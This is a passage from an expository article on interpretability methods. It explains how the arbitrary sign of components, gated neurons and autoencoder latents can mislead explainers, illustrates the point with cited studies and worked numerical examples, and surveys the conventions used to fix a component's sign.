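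The table of predicted tokens lists what the whole model tends to predict where the subcomponent is in use. It doesn't isolate the subcomponent's own effect, so a token may appear there even if the subcomponent makes it less likely. The labels also have faults unrelated to sign. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the labels missed two query subcomponents whose main role is to respond just after the first token of a text.

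### Tying weights to activation features

VPD evaluates its subcomponents using the model's final predictions, which are a distant signal for a matrix deep inside a large network. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) instead train a matrix's components to reproduce that matrix's own output. Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), also links each component, which has a read direction v and a write direction u, to one latent of a sparse autoencoder.

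Ideally, the method would measure these links by experiment. A component's write effect on a latent is the latent's activation with the component minus its activation without it. If the activation is 8 with the component and 5 without it, the write effect is 3. The read effect is the change in the component's use when we set a latent to zero. Neither effect depends on the component's polarity.

Pairing 36,864 components with as many latents gives about 1.36 billion pairs to test at every training step. ASPD avoids this by fixing the pairs in advance, so that component c is switched on exactly when latent c is active. It reconstructs the matrix's output as the sum of (v·x)u over the active components, about 32 per token. The same latents must also reconstruct the model's activation vector.

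A latent's sign is fixed because the latent counts as active only above zero. But v is separate from the direction the latent reads, so v·x can be positive or negative while the latent is active. Flipping the signs of both u and v changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss, so the component's sign is as arbitrary as in VPD.

Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input, is a special case in which v is also the latent's read direction. A component is then active only when v·x is positive, so its sign is fixed, as in a ReLU autoencoder. ASPD separates v from the read direction, so the sign is no longer fixed.

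On larger models, ASPD's components were much easier to interpret than VPD's. In intruder detection, where guessing is right 20 percent of the time, the judge was right 62 percent of the time for ASPD on a matrix from Gemma 2 2B and 57 percent on one from Qwen3-8B. VPD scored 20 and 22 percent. Counting only uses with a causal importance above 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, raised VPD's scores only to 22 and 26 percent. The comparison covers one matrix per model. VPD also requires that the components add up to the original matrix and that the model tolerate the removal of unimportant ones in any combination, and ASPD drops both requirements.

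The free sign affects Cao and colleagues' measure of how components interact. On tokens where both components are active, they score the influence of component 1 on a later component 2 by multiplying component 1's activation by u₁·v₂. Reversing component 1 leaves the score unchanged, but reversing component 2 flips the score's sign, as with VPD's attributions.

They apply a score of this kind to GPT-2 Small on the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". In one attention head, they report that a component for female words suppresses a component that predicts male names and promotes one that predicts female names. The signs of the scores alone cannot support this interpretation, because if the male-name component has a negative activation here, a negative score means the other component strengthens it.

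Cao and colleagues take the absolute value of the three-factor product for pairs of query and key components on a particular text. That product doesn't depend on polarity, so its sign shows whether the pair raises or lowers attention, and the absolute value discards this information. They partly make up for this by deleting selected pairs from the weights and recording how the attention pattern changes.

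Another test checks whether a component's effect matches its meaning. Cao and colleagues pair each component with the latent of an independent autoencoder that it seems to raise most, and a language model judges whether the two respond to similar texts. They score each latent by multiplying the average absolute value of the component's activation by the dot product of u with the latent's read direction. If that average is 5 and the dot products with two latents are 0.8 and −0.9, the scores are 4 and −4.5, so the formula picks the first latent. Reversing the component changes the scores to −4 and 4.5, so the formula picks the second.

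If the component's activation is always −5, the original convention leads to the wrong choice, because the component lowers the first latent and raises the second. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem when selecting which components to edit by using the signed activation instead. Transcoder components also avoid it, because their activations are never negative when they are in use. The matching test may therefore understate how well ASPD and VPD perform relative to transcoders. ASPD and the transcoder scored about the same on this test, where zero is the level of random pairs. ASPD scored 1.02 on GPT-2 Small and 0.61 on Qwen3-8B, while the transcoder scored 0.94 and 0.64.

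## Gated neurons: which signs the network itself fixes

A VPD subcomponent has no preferred sign because its dot product with the input enters its contribution without passing through a nonlinear function. A language model's neuron, meaning one hidden unit of an MLP layer, does apply a nonlinear function between reading and writing. The model trained with that function in place, and the function determines which changes of sign and scale leave the model's behaviour the same.

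In many older networks the function is a ReLU. With read direction w, bias b and write direction w_out, the neuron contributes

ReLU(w·x + b) w_out.

As with a latent in a ReLU autoencoder, we can multiply a neuron's w and b by a positive number and divide w_out by it without changing the neuron's contribution, but a negative number produces a different neuron. The neuron's polarity is a fact about the model being explained, because its ReLU is part of that model and not chosen by the researchers, as an autoencoder's is.

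The ReLU also stops us from mixing neurons. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations of 3 and −1, so their activations are 3 and 0. If we replace the neurons with their sum and difference, the pre-activations become 2 and 4, and the ReLU leaves both unchanged. Undoing the mixture then gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0.

Reconstructing a ReLU network's weights from its outputs requires a separate step to recover the signs. The output changes slope where a neuron's w·x + b = 0, and reversing the signs of both w and b gives the same boundary. Suppose the slope along some line is 5 before the boundary and 7 after it. The neuron may switch on at the boundary and add 2 to a background slope of 5, or it may switch off there and stop subtracting 2 from a background slope of 7. The change in slope is the same in both cases, so finding the boundary does not determine which side the neuron is active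 on.

Newer models mostly replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU or Swish, where

Swish(u) = u/(1 + e^(−u)).

Swish is close to u for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28 near u = −1.28. Because of this curve, rescaling w_out cannot offset even a positive rescaling of w. For example, Swish(3) is 2.86 and Swish(6) is 5.99, which is more than twice as much, so halving w_out would not compensate for doubling w.

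### Three vectors and one free factor

Many current models, including Llama and OLMo, use gated neurons, which have two read directions. The most common design is SwiGLU, in which a neuron contributes

Swish(w_gate·x) (w_in·x) w_out.

We call w_gate·x the gate value and w_in·x the input value. The neuron's activation is the input value multiplied by Swish of the gate value. Gemma's neurons have the same form, with GELU in place of Swish.

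The input value enters the product directly, so we can multiply w_in by any non-zero number and divide w_out by the same number without changing what the neuron adds to the layer's output. Using −1 reverses both vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list this flip as a symmetry of gated neurons.

The sign of the gate vector, by contrast, cannot be reversed without changing what the neuron computes. Reversing w_gate changes Swish from 2.86 to −0.14 when the gate value is 3, and from −0.27 to 0.73 when it is −1. Restoring the original output would take a factor of about −20 in the first case and about −0.4 in the second, so no single rescaling of w_in or w_out works for both.

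The table shows the four possible combinations of signs for an invented neuron. The last column uses the original w_out throughout.

| Gate value | Input value | Activation | Activation after flipping w_in and w_out | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | −5.7 | 5.7 w_out |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | 5.7 | −5.7 w_out |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | 0.54 | −0.54 w_out |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0.54 w_out |

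A positive activation can come from two positive values or two negative ones. The flip swaps positive and negative activations, but never moves an input from a positive gate to a negative one.

Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the cosine between them unchanged but reverses the signs of their cosines with w_gate. The individual signs of those two cosines are therefore arbitrary, but their absolute values and the sign of their product are not.

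Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons in a way that respects this. They use the signed cosine between w_in and w_out, but only the absolute value of the cosine between w_gate and w_out. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. If w_in and w_out point roughly the same way, the neuron is an enrichment neuron, which strengthens a direction it detects. If they point roughly opposite ways, it is a depletion neuron, which weakens that direction. Both kinds have a "conditional" version, in which w_gate is roughly perpendicular to w_out.

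In one of their examples, a neuron's w_in and w_out both represent "review" as the next word, while w_gate represents the prediction of a verb. When the model predicts a verb, the neuron strengthens "review" if the input points towards that word and weakens it further if the input points away. If the gate value is slightly negative, Swish is negative too, and both effects reverse. The names "enrichment" and "depletion" therefore describe a neuron's behaviour only when its gate value is positive.

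In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. The flip does not change this cosine, so the pattern cannot come from an arbitrary choice of polarity. Flipping neurons would, however, change a similar plot of the signed cosine between w_gate and w_out.

The cosines can also depend on whether software folds RMSNorm's learned constants into w_gate and w_in or leaves them separate. The model's outputs are the same either way. Suppose w_in is (1, 1), w_out is (1, −1) and the constants are 3 and 1. Before folding, the cosine between w_in and w_out is 0. Folding changes w_in to (3, 1) and the cosine to 0.45. Comparing cosines across models therefore requires treating these constants the same way in each. Some models, such as OLMo, have no such constants.

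Gerstner and Schütze also found many neurons whose two read directions are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking. For such a neuron, choosing the polarity that makes the cosine between w_gate and w_in positive would be almost arbitrary. The weights also give little indication of which sign combinations will be common on real text.

### The "again" neuron

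Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, ran OLMo-7B-0424 on 45,734 texts containing about 20 million tokens and counted how often each of the four combinations occurred for every neuron. For each combination, they also recorded the average and most extreme values and the 16 texts that produced the strongest response. Earlier tools for browsing neurons were mostly built for functions like ReLU, where the largest positive activations are the obvious examples to collect.

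Gerstner and Schütze's main case is neuron 9634 in layer 31, the model's last layer. Its write direction closely matches the direction that raises the score of "again" and a few similar tokens. Both of its read directions point the opposite way. Because the two read directions are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and input values to usually have the same sign, which would make most activations positive.

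Instead, 67.7 percent of the neuron's activations had a positive gate value and a negative input value. In the strongest of these cases, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze see no obvious connection with "again", but the signs suggest a possible one. The activation is negative and w_out points towards "again", so the neuron lowers the score of "again" where a different adverb comes next.

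When the gate and input values were both positive, they found no pattern. The strongest example was on the word "door", followed by "often", and the next strongest was on the end of "volcanoes", followed by "body". They also found no obvious pattern when the gate value was negative and the input value was positive.

The clearest examples came from the 17.34 percent of activations where both values were negative. In the strongest of these, "again" was often the correct next token or a plausible one, for instance after "once". The read directions point away from "again", so two negative values mean the model's vector already points towards it. Their product, the activation, is positive, so the neuron raises the score of "again" further.

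In its most readable cases, this neuron strengthens what it detects because the gate is negative. Judged by its weights alone, it would look like a depletion neuron, because w_in and w_out point in nearly opposite directions.

A list of the highest activations would miss these cases even though their activations are positive. The neuron's largest activation is 3.48 when both values are positive, but at most 1.58 when both are negative. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so with a negative gate the input value must be at least 5.7 in absolute value to reach 1.58. With a gate value of 3, an input value of about 0.55 is enough. The top of a combined ranking is therefore filled with the unreadable examples, such as "door".

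An explainer has to group the examples by the sign of the gate value before ranking them. Adding a list of the most negative activations would not help, because it would start at −5.12 and show the adverb cases. Flipping w_in and w_out would not help either, because it would only give the "again" cases small negative activations instead of small positive ones.

Gerstner and Schütze chose this one neuron to demonstrate their tool. It shows that a readable role can occur in a minority combination with small activations, but not how often that happens. Across neurons, they found a strong negative correlation between two quantities that don't depend on polarity: the cosine of w_in with w_out, and the share of tokens with a positive gate value. Neurons that weaken what they detect tend to have a positive gate more often than neurons that strengthen it.

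### Grammar below zero

In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested experimentally whether negative gate values matter despite producing only small numbers. They argue that many researchers still treat a neuron as active only when its pre-activation is positive, a habit left over from ReLU, although GELU and Swish let negative values through.

They focused on Wasserstein neurons, whose values across many inputs have a distribution very different from a Gaussian. The pre-activation is the gate value in gated models such as Llama, and the only value the neuron computes from its input in ungated models such as Pythia.

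The intervention set these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero. Doing this to a small set of neurons made the models considerably worse at predicting text and sharply lowered their scores on two tests of grammar, BLiMP and TSE. As a control, Kong and colleagues applied the same edit to many more neurons of other kinds, enough to damage text prediction equally. That left the grammar scores largely intact but did more harm on tests unrelated to grammar.

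The control matters because zeroing any large group of neurons is likely to hurt a model somewhere. The two edits harmed the model equally overall but damaged different abilities, so general weakening alone does not explain the loss of grammar. The extra prediction errors were also concentrated on the tokens that give a sentence its structure.

The experiment shows that the negative side of these neurons carries information the model uses for grammar, but not that a negative pre-activation suppresses anything. In a gated neuron, a negative gate value reverses the contribution the input value would otherwise have made, which may raise or lower a token's score. The finding also comes from a small group of neurons that Kong and colleagues selected for their unusual distributions, so the negative side of an ordinary neuron may matter much less.

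### Counting each sign separately

In 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. Much of the earlier pessimism came from finding unrelated texts among a neuron's examples. If a neuron's positive and negative activations have different roles, mixing their examples would make even an interpretable neuron's examples look unrelated.

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "neuron pole" and counts poles rather than neurons. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable,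 by its most generous measure. That project assessed whole neurons in another model with weaker tools, so comparing the two results doesn't show the effect of separating the signs.

Poles are a sensible unit because they don't depend on polarity. Flipping the signs of w_in and w_out swaps the names "positive" and "negative" but keeps the same inputs together. But the 90 percent figure doesn't carry over to whole neurons. A hundred neurons have 200 poles, of which 180 would have one main job. If the other 20 poles all belonged to different neurons, only 80 neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

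Each pole also combines two of the four sign combinations. The positive pole of the "again" neuron includes both the unreadable examples with two positive values and the readable ones with two negative values. An audit limited to activations above 2 would include no "again" cases. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on how far the audit goes into weak activations, which tend to add related topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

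The audit tool can also make a pole look less coherent than it is. In some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated examples, the next word was "boat". The tool did not detect this connection because it used only the text before each activation.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more systematic evidence that both ends of a neuron's activation range matter. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Neurons had most of their influence on later computation when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so collecting only the highest activations would miss one of the two ranges where a neuron matters most.

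Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that small activations, which would include many of those with a negative gate, contribute little on average. But an average over all text can hide damage to a particular ability, as the grammar experiment illustrates.

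The 92.2 percent figure also depends on which neurons the test includes. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong account inneratom-ai (2026) notes that the test left one block untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule, rather than 7.8 percent. In tests of 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that within each family of dense models (those without experts), larger models need more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results measure how many neurons a model needs, but they don't show whether each pole has one job. The same group has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90 percent estimate.

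### What a neuron writes

A pole's role usually means what the neuron responds to. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what each neuron contributes to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

The words "at once" matter here because a neuron's activation has only one sign on any given token, so it never adds w_out and −w_out together. The two directions could represent unrelated concepts, and the neuron could still pass this test on every token. The finding is therefore compatible with the two ends needing separate labels, which the audit of two-sided autoencoder latents also supported.

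Shone and Dunlap illustrate their approach with neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It helps produce the token "John" in prompts about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John. The prompts have little in common except that name, so the neuron's output explains its behaviour better than its inputs do.

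When this neuron's gate is open (the gate value is positive), its activation is always negative, so it writes along −w_out, the direction that promotes "John". An explainer who looked up the tokens that w_out promotes would be describing a direction the neuron hardly uses. Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out would make these activations positive and the new w_out promote "John", without changing the model.

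That remedy works because the activation always has the same sign when the gate is open. But the "again" neuron has strong activations of both signs, so some of its important activations will be negative whichever polarity we choose.

The choice of sign matters when researchers use neurons to steer a model. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered models about as well as trained methods do by adding neurons' write directions to the activations. Steering towards "John" with neuron 2760 would require adding −w_out, because adding w_out would push the model away from the name.

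## How explainers read negative activations

Neuron 2760 raises the score of "John" when its activation is negative, so an explainer who took the minus sign to mean suppression would wrongly say that the neuron lowers the score. This mistake is easy to make because researchers use "negative" for three different things.

A negative activation means a component's response to its input is negative under some sign convention. A negative effect on a token means the component lowers that token's score. Inhibition means one component makes another less active. Each of the three can occur without the others.

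Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has published figures for a component whose activation is 8.81 on the token "crypt" and −3.14 on the token "like". The table shows how these activations change the scores of two possible next tokens, "eg" and "largeDownload".

| Activation | Scored token | Change in score per unit of activation | Total change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.81 | "eg" | +0.84 | +7.44 |
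| 8.81 | "largeDownload" | −0.73 | −6.44 |
| −3.14 | "eg" | +0.90 | −2.83 |
| −3.14 | "largeDownload" | −0.70 | +2.20 |

The third column is the effect of the write direction, which is the total change divided by the activation. The negative activation raises the score of "largeDownload", and the positive one lowers it. Reversing the component's polarity would flip the signs in the first and third columns but not the last.

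The layout of Apollo's page can also mislead readers. Judging by the signs and sizes, each list of score changes appears one token after the token it describes. The list next to "crypt" shows "largeDownload" rising by 1.57, which fits the activation of −1.75 on the previous token. A reader who paired that list with the 8.81 in the same row would get the direction wrong.

A token's score and its probability can also move in opposite directions, because the probability depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only options and have equal scores. A component that raises the score of "cat" by 1 and the score of "dog" by 3 lowers the probability of "cat" from 50 to 12 percent.

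A component can promote a token by inhibiting another component that suppresses it. For example, if component B lowers the score of "Paris" by 0.5 per unit of activation, and component A reduces B's activation from 5 to 2, then A raises the score of "Paris" by 1.5.

### What explainers see

Whether an explainer can confuse these meanings depends on what the prompt or screen shows. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The prompt listed each text's tokens with their activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, so no activation appeared with a minus sign. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of scale, setting every negative value to 0 and the neuron's highest activation to 10.

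This format prevents the explainer from misreading a minus sign, but it also hides all negative activations. In GPT-2 the hidden activations were small, because its neurons use GELU and never activate below about −0.17. A gated neuron's negative activations can be as large as its positive ones, so the same format could hide half of its behaviour, including the most common sign combination of the "again" neuron.

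Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, therefore collected separate examples for each sign when they labelled the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron got one label for its most positive activations and another for its most negative ones. They gave the explainer passages with the most active tokens in double braces, without activation values. In their tests, this format gave better simulation scores than a list of tokens and activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also marks the strongest tokens instead of printing their values.

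Removing the numbers keeps the minus sign out of the prompt, but a heading can still mislead. Choi and colleagues show a neuron that responds to opposite coasts of the United States. Its positive examples mention the eastern Sierra and breweries on the east coast. Its strongest negative responses are to examples that mention Portland and Puget Sound, but these appear under the heading "Minimally Activating", which a reader could take to mean that the neuron barely responds to them.

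Choi and colleagues say that a neuron's two sides are often related, but they don't count how often. The two sides can also be much less closely related than east and west. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses their labels and examples to study how a model chooses between "has" and "have". One neuron in that analysis has the English word "it" among its positive examples and Russian words for "who" and "person" among its negative ones. The paper describes it as a language-dependent neuron for singular nouns and third-person pronouns. The examples don't show what the neuron does to the output, so they don't support the label "suppresses Russian", which someone might have written after seeing the Russian words next to minus signs.

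Some prompts add that information by listing the tokens that the write direction favours. Neuronpedia offers a labelling method, *np_max-act-logits*, that gives the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten highest-scoring tokens. In May 2025 it also added the highest-scoring tokens to its version of OpenAI's method. A latent that is never negative directly raises these tokens' scores, but a component with both signs lowers them whenever its activation is negative.

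Neither description mentions the lowest-scoring tokens. Leaving them out gives an explainer one less reason to write "suppresses X", but the explainer would then miss a latent that mainly lowers the scores of certain tokens. Human readers see both lists on Neuronpedia. Its page for a latent about brain cells has "neurons" at 3.47 and "neuron" at 3.05 on the positive side. The negative side begins with "Vend" at −0.85, followed by "aid", "weather", "edd" and "Carnival". The negative scores are much smaller in magnitude and the tokens have no common theme, so a label such as "suppresses carnivals" would probably describe noise.

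When language models label features, they sometimes describe the activation values shown in the prompt. On Neuronpedia, a latent for the name Max has the label "the name 'Max' specifically, especially with a high activation value". The phrase about a high value describes the numbers in the prompt rather than the text. This example involves the size of the activation, but a model could copy a minus sign into a label in the same way.

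Ablation measures a component's effect directly, by removing the component and running the model again. Liu and Deng (2026) use it in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* because labels written from activating texts cannot specify what would change without the latent. They chose latents whose highest-scoring tokens share a theme, set each latent to zero, and recorded the change in the score of its top token. Across the layers they tested in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for latents whose top tokens had no common theme. Liu and Deng report the size of the change without its sign, so the figures show that the latents affect these tokens' scores, but not whether they raise or lower them.

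In Liu and Deng's token lists, one Gemma-2-9B latent has "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" among its top tokens. Words with opposite meanings can therefore lie on the same side of a component, so an explainer shouldn't assume that a latent that promotes "trust" suppresses "distrust".

Ablation also reverses signs. If a token's score is 7 with a component and 4 without it, ablation changes the score by −3, so the component contributes +3. A list of ablation effects would put this token on the negative side even though the component promotes it.

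### How often do explainers get the sign wrong?

An online post with graphs of features in GPT-2 made an error of this last kind. Its caption described two groups of coloured tokens as those most promoted and most suppressed by ablating a feature. A reader pointed out that the names of the graphs made sense only the other way round. The author agreed and changed the caption, because the tokens were the ones that the feature itself promotes or suppresses. The case shows that people who know the subject can reverse a sign, but the error was in a caption rather than a label, and it concerned an ablation effect rather than a negative activation.

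The label "Suppresses riding", from the work on ROTATE, is closer to the error at issue, because it is wrong whenever the neuron's activation is negative. But Avrahamy and colleagues define the lowest-scoring tokens of a neuron's vector as the ones the neuron suppresses, so a label based on this definition can be wrong even if no one misread a minus sign.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn their labelling model that the absolute sign is arbitrary, which suggests that they thought a misreading likely enough to guard against. This evidence is indirect, because they don't describe any mistakes that led to the warning or compare the labels with ones written without it.

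No published study appears to count how often explainers mistake a negative activation for suppression, or to label the same components again after flipping their signs. The nearest figures come from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which analyses cases where a trained explainer's description scored zero for not matching the existing label. Poor original labels accounted for 43.5 percent of these failures, real mistakes by the explainer for 27 percent, rarely active features for 18 percent and errors by the judge for 11 percent. The breakdown has no category for signs, and it covers only failures, so it doesn't mean that 43.5 percent of all labels are poor.

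A wrong label can influence the people who check it. In *DECODE* (2026), experts looked for faults in automatic labels. One expert could not find a concept in a feature's examples, so they borrowed a candidate, "careful examination of records", from a cluster of automatic explanations. Another read the clusters before the examples and then looked for the pattern they suggested. Both found mismatches when they examined the examples closely, and marked the labels for revision. A wrong label such as "suppresses X" would be harder to catch by reading the examples, because examples of X in the activating texts would seem to support it.

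There is better evidence for a different error, treating negative activations as if the component were inactive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) documents this error in the search for neurons that respond to one particular language. An existing method, LAPE, measures how often a neuron's activation is above zero in each language. It then scales these rates to sum to one and computes their entropy, which is low when a few languages account for most of the total.

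Suppose a neuron is positive on 90 percent of tokens in one language and 10 percent in each of four others. The entropy is about 65 percent of its maximum. If we reverse the sign of every activation, the rates become 10 percent in the first language and 90 percent in the others, and the entropy rises to about 92 percent. The neuron distinguishes the first language as well as before, but LAPE would now score it as barely language-specific. The 2026 paper shows four real neurons that are negative for their target language and positive for the rest, all of which LAPE missed. It shows four more that LAPE excluded from the start because they were rarely positive in any language.

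These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. But *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* criticises the same habit in neuron research more generally, and it also appears in the tools. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the browser Neuroscope displays each neuron's top activations. OpenAI's later Transformer Debugger also shows examples from the bottom of the range, but neither tool separates the four sign combinations of a gated neuron.

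### Suppression measured by its effect

Components do suppress outputs, and researchers can measure this without relying on the sign of the activation. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, do so in image classifiers. They use "contribution" for a single number, a hidden unit's effect on one chosen output, and not for the vector that a component adds. The simplest version is

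contribution = h × (change in the output per unit of h),

where h is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 and every unit of activation lowers the score for "panda" by 0.5. Its contribution is −2, so it suppresses "panda" even though its activation is positive.

This situation is common in ResNet-50, the main network in the study, because its ReLUs prevent negative activations. All suppression in such a network comes from units with positive activations. Melander and colleagues compare this suppression to inhibition in biological vision, and point out that a map of activations alone cannot show it.

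As with VPD's attributions to output tokens, a component's polarity doesn't affect the result. Melander and colleagues mostly use a more stable version of the formula, called Integrated Gradients. It averages the output's response over several steps between a baseline and the actual input, and the contributions then add up to the output being explained.

The sign still depends on which output the researcher picks. Melander and colleagues normally use the score of the class that the network ranks first, so a negative contribution means that the unit lowers that class's score on that image, though it may raise another's. Their software also offers the network's uncertainty as a target, in which case a negative contribution means that the unit reduces the uncertainty. A label such as "inhibitory unit" is incomplete unless it names the output it refers to.

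Melander and colleagues computed contributions for 50,000 images. In the early layers, channels that made strong positive contributions also tended to make strong negative ones. A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter at different places in an image, so it could raise the score through one part of the image and lower it through another. Calling such a channel either supportive or inhibitory would be misleading. The link between positive and negative contributions weakened in later layers.

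They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations, to find groups of channels that act together. For the class "black widow", they removed 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the two groups most tied to that class. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. Disabling a class took fewer removals when channels were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation. The drop in accuracy confirms that the removed channels supported the class. To confirm suppression in the same way, a researcher would remove channels with negative contributions and check that the score rises.

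### Excitation and inhibition in the same image

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha et al., 2024) studies how earlier parts of a vision network inhibit a later part. Its example is a feature for bananas. A duck's bill has a similar colour and shape, so the network needs a way to stop the feature from responding to ducks.

Hamblin and colleagues give two reasons against interpreting a feature's negative activations by looking at the images that give it its most negative value before the ReLU. First, because of the ReLU, later layers cannot distinguish −1 from −10, so the network has no reason to make the value very negative. Second, the images are hard to relate to the feature beyond the early layers. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, they look like the strongest positive examples with the colours reversed, such as black above orange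 instead of orange above black. In late layers, their relation to the positive examples seems arbitrary. In an experiment, people learned to predict the negative images from the positive ones for the first layer but not for later ones.

The first objection applies only where a ReLU discards negative values. A gated neuron or a VPD subcomponent passes them on, so they can affect the rest of the model. The second objection is consistent with the audit of two-sided autoencoder latents, in which the positive and negative ends were rarely opposites.

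Hamblin and colleagues look instead for images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. For each unit in an earlier layer, they multiply the unit's activation by the feature's sensitivity to it. They add up the positive products to get the total excitation, E⁺, and the sizes of the negative products to get the total inhibition, E⁻. The feature's value before the ReLU is then approximately

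E⁺ − E⁻.

Three invented images show why the two totals are more informative than their difference.

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Value before the ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Duck's bill | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Banana beside a duck | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The blank wall and the duck's bill give the same negative value, but only the duck's bill would activate the feature without the inhibition. In the third image, the inhibition is just as strong, but the activation is positive. The sign of the activation therefore doesn't indicate whether other units are inhibiting the feature.

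The approximation worked well in several image classifiers. When Hamblin and colleagues compared the difference between the totals with the actual class scores, the correlation was close to perfect for most layers. The correlation failed to hold when they traced the effects back to individual pixels, and it was weaker in some network designs.

Hamblin and colleagues applied the method to a curve-detecting unit in InceptionV1. In some images, a curve in one place excited the unit and a differently oriented curve elsewhere inhibited it, which a coloured map of the image makes easy to see. In other images, both effects came from the same spot. For these, they generated one synthetic image that exaggerates whatever excites the unit and another that exaggerates whatever inhibits it.

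The images that gave another unit its most negative activations suggested that it was a detector turned off by low-frequency patterns (broad, gradual changes in brightness). Hamblin and colleagues argue that the negative weights matter when an image contains both such patterns and something that excites the unit, because they keep its activation moderate. They do not think the network learned these weights to produce large negative values for low-frequency patterns.

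Even strong inhibition measured in this way may have nothing to do with a feature's meaning. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so an unrelated feature can add to the activation of the one under study. If it adds 2 and a negative weight subtracts 2, the method measures both excitation and inhibition, although the image contains nothing relevant to the feature. Hamblin and colleagues investigate this possibility with a toy network that computes absolute values. An explainer who labelled such a feature "inhibited by X" would be right about the direction of the effect but would mistake the removal of interference for a distinction the network makes between two concepts.

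## Conventions and tests that keep labels honest

The arbitrary sign of a principal component can change even within one program. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, ran two standard MATLAB routines on the same small matrix and got opposite signs for three of the four components. One of the routines includes a random step, so its signs may also change from one run to the next. An explainer who labels a component after each run could describe opposite ends of it.

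A fixed rule for choosing the sign prevents this, but the rules in use can give the same component different signs. Suppose a component has the direction v = (0.70, −0.71). After we subtract the mean, its activations a on seven texts are 8, 1, 1, 1, 1, −6 and −6. The speaker lies in the two texts with activation −6 and is honest in the other five. For each rule in the table, we calculate one number and reverse the component if that number is negative.

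| Number that must be positive | Value in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of v with the largest absolute value | −0.71 | Reverse |
| Activation with the largest absolute value | 8 | Keep |
| Sum of sign(a) × a² | 64 + 4 − 72 = −4 | Reverse |
| Average of a³ (skewness) | (512 + 4 − 432)/7 = 12 | Keep |
| Average a on honest texts minus average a on lying texts | 2.4 − (−6) = 8.4 | Keep |

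### Rules based on the largest number

Numerical libraries mostly use one of the first two rules. A function in HyperSpy, a Python library for analysing multidimensional data, lets the user choose either. Scikit-learn switched from one to the other in *Version 1.5* (2024), according to its release notes. It had based the signs of its principal components on the transformed data (the activations), and now bases them on the entries of v so that all its PCA routines return the same signs. In the example, that update would reverse the component, and a label stored for its positive end would now be on the wrong end.

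*Laplacian Canonization* (2023) describes a geometric version of the rule for choosing the sign of v. The method finds the coordinate axis closest to v and flips v if necessary so that its component along that axis is positive. If several axes tie, the method uses their sum instead. But if v is (0.71, −0.71), the sum is (1, 1), which is at right angles to v and so can't determine its sign.

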